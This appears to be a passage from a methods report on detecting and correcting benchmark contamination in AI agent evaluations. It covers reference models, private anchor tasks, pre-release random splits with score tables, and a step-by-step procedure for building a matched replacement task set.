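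Krsteski and Meyer propose looking for old tasks that agents find easier than their features predict. They give two examples from SWE-bench Verified. Agents solved one task, which OpenAI had discussed as a case of contamination, 72% of the time, better than predicted. They solved another, which OpenAI had flagged for missing information, only 9% of the time, worse than predicted. But the predicted difficulty of both tasks was almost exactly average, so comparing each with the benchmark's average would have shown the same thing. A task can also be easier than average without any contamination.

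Using reference models from before the leak removes the circularity if the dates are right, because a model can't have trained on material that didn't yet exist. But the relevant date may be much earlier than the benchmark's release. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public repositories, where the fixes were available before anyone collected them.

Older models are also weaker. A run by a model that succeeds only 5% of the time provides about a fifth as much information on difficulty as a run by one that succeeds half the time. Older models may also fail for different reasons than newer ones, and results from the two versions of GPT-4 poorly predicted how METR's change of suite affected GPT-5. Models from just before the leak are therefore more useful than the oldest ones.

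Using models from several developers helps if only one developer trained on the old tasks. With one exposed model out of four, the error in the example falls from 0.62 to about 0.16 logits (four percentage points). It doesn't help if the tasks were on the open web and every developer collected them. OpenAI's red-teaming shows that this is a serious possibility for SWE-bench Verified. A builder can estimate the difference between the forms separately for each developer's models. If the estimates disagree, this suggests that exposure or other interactions are distorting the calibration. The estimates could still agree if all the models were exposed.

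The strongest reply is to use anchor tasks, which the builder produced with the old form but never released. If the agent solves 65% of the public tasks and 50% of anchors that were equally hard at the time, the builder can interpret the difference without exposed models. The builder can also use the anchors to estimate the reference models' abilities, so that calibrating the new tasks doesn't depend on the public ones.

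This works only if the anchors resemble the public tasks and there are enough of them. A builder who kept the hardest tasks private would see a gap in scores even if nothing had leaked. With ten anchors and the spread of difficulty assumed in the previous section, chance in which tasks were selected could move an agent's average on the anchors by up to 18 points in 95% of cases. A larger, randomly drawn set of anchors would be better, but it could also serve as the replacement form itself.

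### Splitting one pool before release

The easiest way to get two equally hard sets of tasks is to write all the tasks at once and split them at random before anyone outside has seen them. The builder publishes one half and keeps the other private. The same authors, instructions and quality checks produced both halves, so any difference in difficulty, even one that nobody thought to measure, comes from chance.

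*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) has 160 public tasks and 80 private ones. The tasks cover eight aspects of teamwork, such as handling conflict and reporting misconduct, with 20 public and ten private tasks for each. All 18 models attempted both sets, and their scores show how closely the two sets match.

| Model | Public | Held out | Difference |
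|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78.7 | 72.7 | +6.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.9 | 75.8 | +1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.6 | 72.9 | −2.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 59.9 | 60.6 | −0.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 43.2 | 49.2 | −6.0 |
| Average difference, all 18 models | | | About 0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the two sets are similarly difficult. The average difference supports this, and no model's difference exceeds its combined error margins. For Gemini 4 Argon, the margins combine to about 7.5 points either way, so its six-point gap is not evidence of contamination. The models were presumably tested before the public tasks were released, so these gaps are a useful baseline. If a future model scored 15 points higher on the public tasks, their release would be a likely reason.

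The comparison can't detect exposure to the tasks' source material. Of the 240 tasks, 146 were adapted from existing benchmarks and datasets, including SWE-bench. A model that trained on the originals could gain equally on both halves.

Separately built benchmarks don't offer the same protection. Ge and colleagues describe SWE-bench Pro as more challenging than SWE-bench Verified, with a wider variety of repositories, so even an uncontaminated model would be expected to score lower on it. SWE-rebench, a large collection of repair tasks drawn from real code changes, can supply many tasks, but those are also becoming training material. One of the collections Srinivasan and colleagues used contains 67,074 published runs on SWE-rebench tasks, many of them successful. A builder who wants fresh tasks from such a source has to choose ones newer than the published runs and still show that they are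 as hard as the old ones.

### A worked procedure for 30 tasks

Suppose a builder wants a public form of 30 tasks and a replacement form of the same size. If nothing is public yet, the builder should write all 60 tasks and fix their graders before splitting them. The builder pairs tasks from the same family with similar expected difficulty, then tosses a coin to decide which task in each pair to publish. This matches the two forms more closely than splitting all 60 at random. Near-copies should instead go in the same form, because training on a public task could teach an agent how to solve a private near-copy.

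The next table estimates the gap between an uncontaminated agent's scores on the two forms. It uses the previous section's assumptions about how much difficulty varies and how much of that variation is shared across models. It ignores random variation between attempts at the same task.

| How the builder splits the 60 tasks | 95% range of the gap | Chance of detecting 15 points of inflation |
|---|---|---|
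| One random draw | ±15 points | 52% |
| Within pairs matched on features (correlation 0.4 with difficulty) | ±13 points | 59% |
| Within pairs matched on five clean reference models | ±11 points | 79% |

Before publishing, the builder should run the reference models on both halves and save the results. Models available then can't have trained on either half, so the results avoid the circularity described above. Running the private half through a developer's service sends those tasks to the developer, so the builder should do this sparingly and get the developer to agree not to train on them.

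Often the old form is already public and no private half exists. The builder then has to fall back on matching:

1. List the family, time band and messiness score of each of the 30 old tasks, and write two candidates for each. For a debugging task that takes people one to two hours and has a messiness score of three, both candidates should also be debugging tasks of that length and messiness.
2. Fix the scaffold, token budget and number of runs for both forms. Choose about five reference models that are close in ability to the suspected agent and as free of exposure as possible. The suspected agent can't be one of them.
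3. Write down the rule for dropping tasks before starting the runs. A reasonable rule flags any task that no reference model solves, or that the two weakest models solve and the two strongest fail. Reviewers who don't know which form a task belongs to then inspect it, and the builder drops it only if they find a defect.
4. Run the reference models on the 30 old tasks and 60 candidates. For each old task, keep the candidate with the closer results.
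5. Run the reference models again on the tasks that remain, and use only these new results to compare the forms.
6. Run the suspected agent on both forms.

Some evidence supports matching by family. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, tested ways of estimating an agent's score from a fifth of a benchmark's tasks. Choosing tasks evenly across categories, such as repository, task type and length, had the lowest median error on five of ten benchmarks. For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks gave a score within 0.8 points of the full result, though that is a single favourable example. Another method did better on each of the other five benchmarks, so categories alone aren't enough.

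Having reviewers inspect tasks with surprising results takes more work than dropping them all, but it avoids tailoring the form to the reference models. Some tasks are unusually hard for particular models without being defective, and they are part of what the old form measured. The same review has to cover the old tasks, because if the builder cleans up only the candidates, the old form keeps its broken tasks and the new one looks easier.

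The repeat runs in step five correct for selecting tasks on lucky results. A candidate task solved in six of ten runs may have a true success rate of 50%, and a builder who picks tasks because they scored 60% will pick many whose scores were high by luck. Their success rate will tend to fall in the next set of runs, which could look like contamination if only the suspected agent made those runs.

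Suppose the suspected agent scores 50% on the old form and 35% on the new one, while the five reference models average 44% and 40%. The new form seems to be four points harder, which leaves 11 points of the agent's drop unexplained. With 30 tasks per form and five clean reference models, the 95% range is about 11 points either way, so the agent's old score could be inflated by anywhere from zero to 22 points. This range doesn't account for differences that the matching missed and that affect the suspected agent more than the reference models. The builder should also report how much exposure the reference models may have had. If their four-point drop came from exposure and not from harder tasks, the full 15 points would be unexplained.
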